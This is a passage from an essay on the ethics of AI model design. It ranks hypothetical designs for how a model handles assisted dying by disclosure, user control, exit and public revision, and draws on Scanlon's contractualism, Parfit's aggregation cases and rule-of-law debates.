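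Weighting the grounds avoids this, because a large gain on one can make up for a small loss on another. Suppose disclosure is worth 2 points, a changeable default 3, exit 3 and public revision 4. Design E then scores 6, C scores 5, D scores 3, B scores 2 and A scores 0. If the developer swaps the weights for a changeable default and public revision, C overtakes E. If it keeps the original weights but raises exit to 7, D comes first. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and there is no obvious basis for choosing one set over another.

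Design B scores lower than C and E under any positive weights, because each of them has all of B's protections and more. In general, one design outscores another under every set of positive weights only if it has all the other's protections and at least one extra. Only this partial ordering is independent of the weights people choose. People can sometimes extend it without agreeing on exact weights. To rank E above C, they need only agree that public revision matters more than a changeable default.

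Weighted totals can also hide who loses. If the developer adds up benefits across everyone affected, a small convenience for a million users can outweigh a grave wrong to one patient. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to rule this out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his account, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To judge a principle, one compares single individuals' objections to it with their objections to the alternatives. Roughly, the best principle is the one whose strongest individual objection is weakest.

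*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) requires such objections to be personal, individual and generic. A patient can object to what a design does to them, but can't add other people's objections to their own. The objection must also rest on what people in that position generally have reason to want, so an eccentric taste doesn't count. These requirements suit a ranking based on complaints, because complaints also belong to particular people.

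The drawback of comparing people one at a time is that the number of people affected hardly matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes a case by Derek Parfit in which Blue and a million other people will all die at 30. We can either let Blue live to 70, or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue stands to lose 35 years and everyone else only five, so comparing people one at a time favours Blue. Parfit thought this conclusion clearly false. But in another of his cases, we can spare Blue 100 days of pain or spare each of many others 10 days, and most people would help Blue. Parfit explained this by saying that people have stronger claims the worse off they are, which would let us favour Blue in the second case and still take numbers into account in the first.

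Scanlon later admitted that he had never thought he had solved the problem. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) quotes his remark that this part of the book "seemed to me least satisfactory". A developer that relied on the strongest complaint alone could choose a design that slightly helps one patient but noticeably burdens everybody else. The rule is safer as a check on whether weighted totals have hidden somebody's serious complaint.

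### Whose complaints count?

Whether design C or design E ranks higher depends on whose complaints the developer considers. Suppose the developer scores complaints from 0 to 10 for two people, a user who dislikes the default answer and a patient whose doctor uses the model to summarise treatment options. The scores are again invented.

| Person | Complaint under design C | Complaint under design E |
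|---|---|---|
| User who dislikes the default | 2 | 5 |
| Patient whose doctor uses the model | 8 | 6 |

The user prefers C because it lets them change the setting today, whereas under E they must wait for the review and then win the argument. The patient is worse off under C because only the doctor can change the setting. Under E, every doctor's model follows the same public rule, and a patients' group can challenge it at the next review. If the developer counts only users, the strongest complaint scores 2 under C and 5 under E, so C ranks higher. If it counts only third parties, the strongest complaint scores 8 under C and 6 under E, so E ranks higher, as it does when the developer counts both groups.

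*Bounded Morality* (2026) expresses the same dependence mathematically. On a contractualist view, it adds up each person's welfare over time and scores an option by the lowest total among the people represented. Leaving someone out can therefore change the answer even when the options stay the same. LaCroix puts developers, companies and end users in one group and everyone their systems affect in another, and expects the most consequential failures where the two groups are distinct. Most testing and customer feedback comes from users, so a developer that simply follows its data will tend to favour C.

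E's advantage for the patient depends on how soon the next review comes, since a terminally ill patient may die before it. If reviews were ten years apart, the patient's complaint under E could easily rise to 8. The developer could reduce both complaints by combining the designs, so that users can change how the model talks to them but not the publicly reviewed rule about what patients must hear.

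Choosing among strict priority, weights and the strongest complaint is another meta-level value choice, as is deciding whose complaints to count. Even the rule that settled six pairs isn't neutral, because someone had to choose the columns. If a column is added for stability, which matters to patients writing advance directives, B scores "yes" and E arguably scores "no", so E no longer beats B. A believer who thinks the question of assisted dying should be closed would count scheduled revision as a defect. The developer can at least choose and publish its method before scoring any designs, just as it should announce how it will count raters' rankings before collecting them.

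### Can a good structure make up for a cruel stance?

In the designs compared so far, the models all give the same answer. Suppose that one developer trains its model to tell disabled patients that they are a burden and ought to consider dying. It publishes this rule, lets users turn it off, makes leaving easy and holds a public review every year. Another developer hides its rule and never lets anyone change it, but its model is accurate and kind. The cruel model ranks higher on all four grounds. If the ranking implies that this model wrongs people less, the ranking is flawed.

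Legal philosophers have had a similar argument about the rule of law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* reports Lon Fuller's view that laws should meet formal standards, such as being public, clear and stable. He thought meeting them would tend to make laws better, since even the worst regimes show "a certain hesitancy about writing cruelties, intolerances, and inhumanities into law". A developer might likewise hesitate to publish the rule about disabled patients. But governments have published and methodically enforced cruel laws, including those that upheld American slavery and South African apartheid. Joseph Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which is a good quality in a knife whatever someone uses it for. Having to publish a stance may make a developer less likely to adopt a cruel one, but publication doesn't make a cruel stance less cruel.

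A better defence of structure is that people usually have to judge arrangements before they know what stance they will get. Nobody outside the second company can tell whether its hidden rule is decent, or will stay decent after the next update. People choosing a general policy for all developers would have reason to require disclosure and revision, because those protections help most when a stance turns out to be bad. This defence doesn't help when we already know how both models respond. A patient who is told they are a burden may be badly hurt before they find the setting, and the annual review can't undo that harm.

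Structure can still outweigh some difference in results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which city officials must remove hazardous waste. They can warn the public and put up barriers, knowing that some curious people will climb over, or remove the waste in secret. More people will suffer lung damage if the officials give warnings, but all of them will have ignored those warnings, whereas anyone hurt by the secret removal will have had no chance to avoid it. Most people think the officials should give warnings. Scanlon's defenders explain that people have reason to want control over the risks they face, and to reject officials who hide information because they think the public can't handle it.

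In that case both policies serve a decent aim, and the difference in harm is presumably modest. If warnings led to thousands of deaths and secrecy to none, far fewer people would choose the warnings. The cruel model has no decent aim. Its patients can object both to what it tells them and to how the developer has used its power, and a ranking based only on the second complaint leaves out the more serious one.

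The ranking is therefore defensible only among stances that are each reasonable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position about robots that keep learning after release. It argues that people should accept the remaining risk of harm only if that risk is limited, justifiable to those who bear it, and open to later reassessment. The cruel model is easy to reassess, but the harm it does is neither limited nor justified.

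This again raises the problem of deciding what is reasonable. The British judge Tom Bingham wanted the rule of law to include respect for human rights, so that a state which persecutes minorities through carefully drafted statutes would violate it. Decades earlier, Raz had objected that reading ideals such as human rights into the rule of law turns it into "a complete social philosophy". Others warn that people will compete to add their own favourite ideals. Similarly, if a developer counted only its own view of assisted dying as reasonable, there would be no other views to rank on the four grounds.

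The minimum standard for content should therefore be low, ruling out only what both sides already reject. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying can agree that a model mustn't show contempt for disabled people, lie about pain relief or encourage someone in a suicidal crisis to end their life. Above that standard, structure should usually determine the ranking, although a sharp cut-off would be artificial. A stance that barely passes shouldn't outrank an excellent one merely because its developer has a better review process, so content should count for more as the likely harm gets worse and fewer people dispute that it is harm.

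Some people will still think the standard is set in the wrong place. Someone who believes that even describing assisted dying as an option makes the developer an accomplice to murder will reject the two-sided answer, whatever settings or reviews accompany it. That person has no reason to accept the ranking of the five designs, though under design E they could argue for a stricter standard at the next review.
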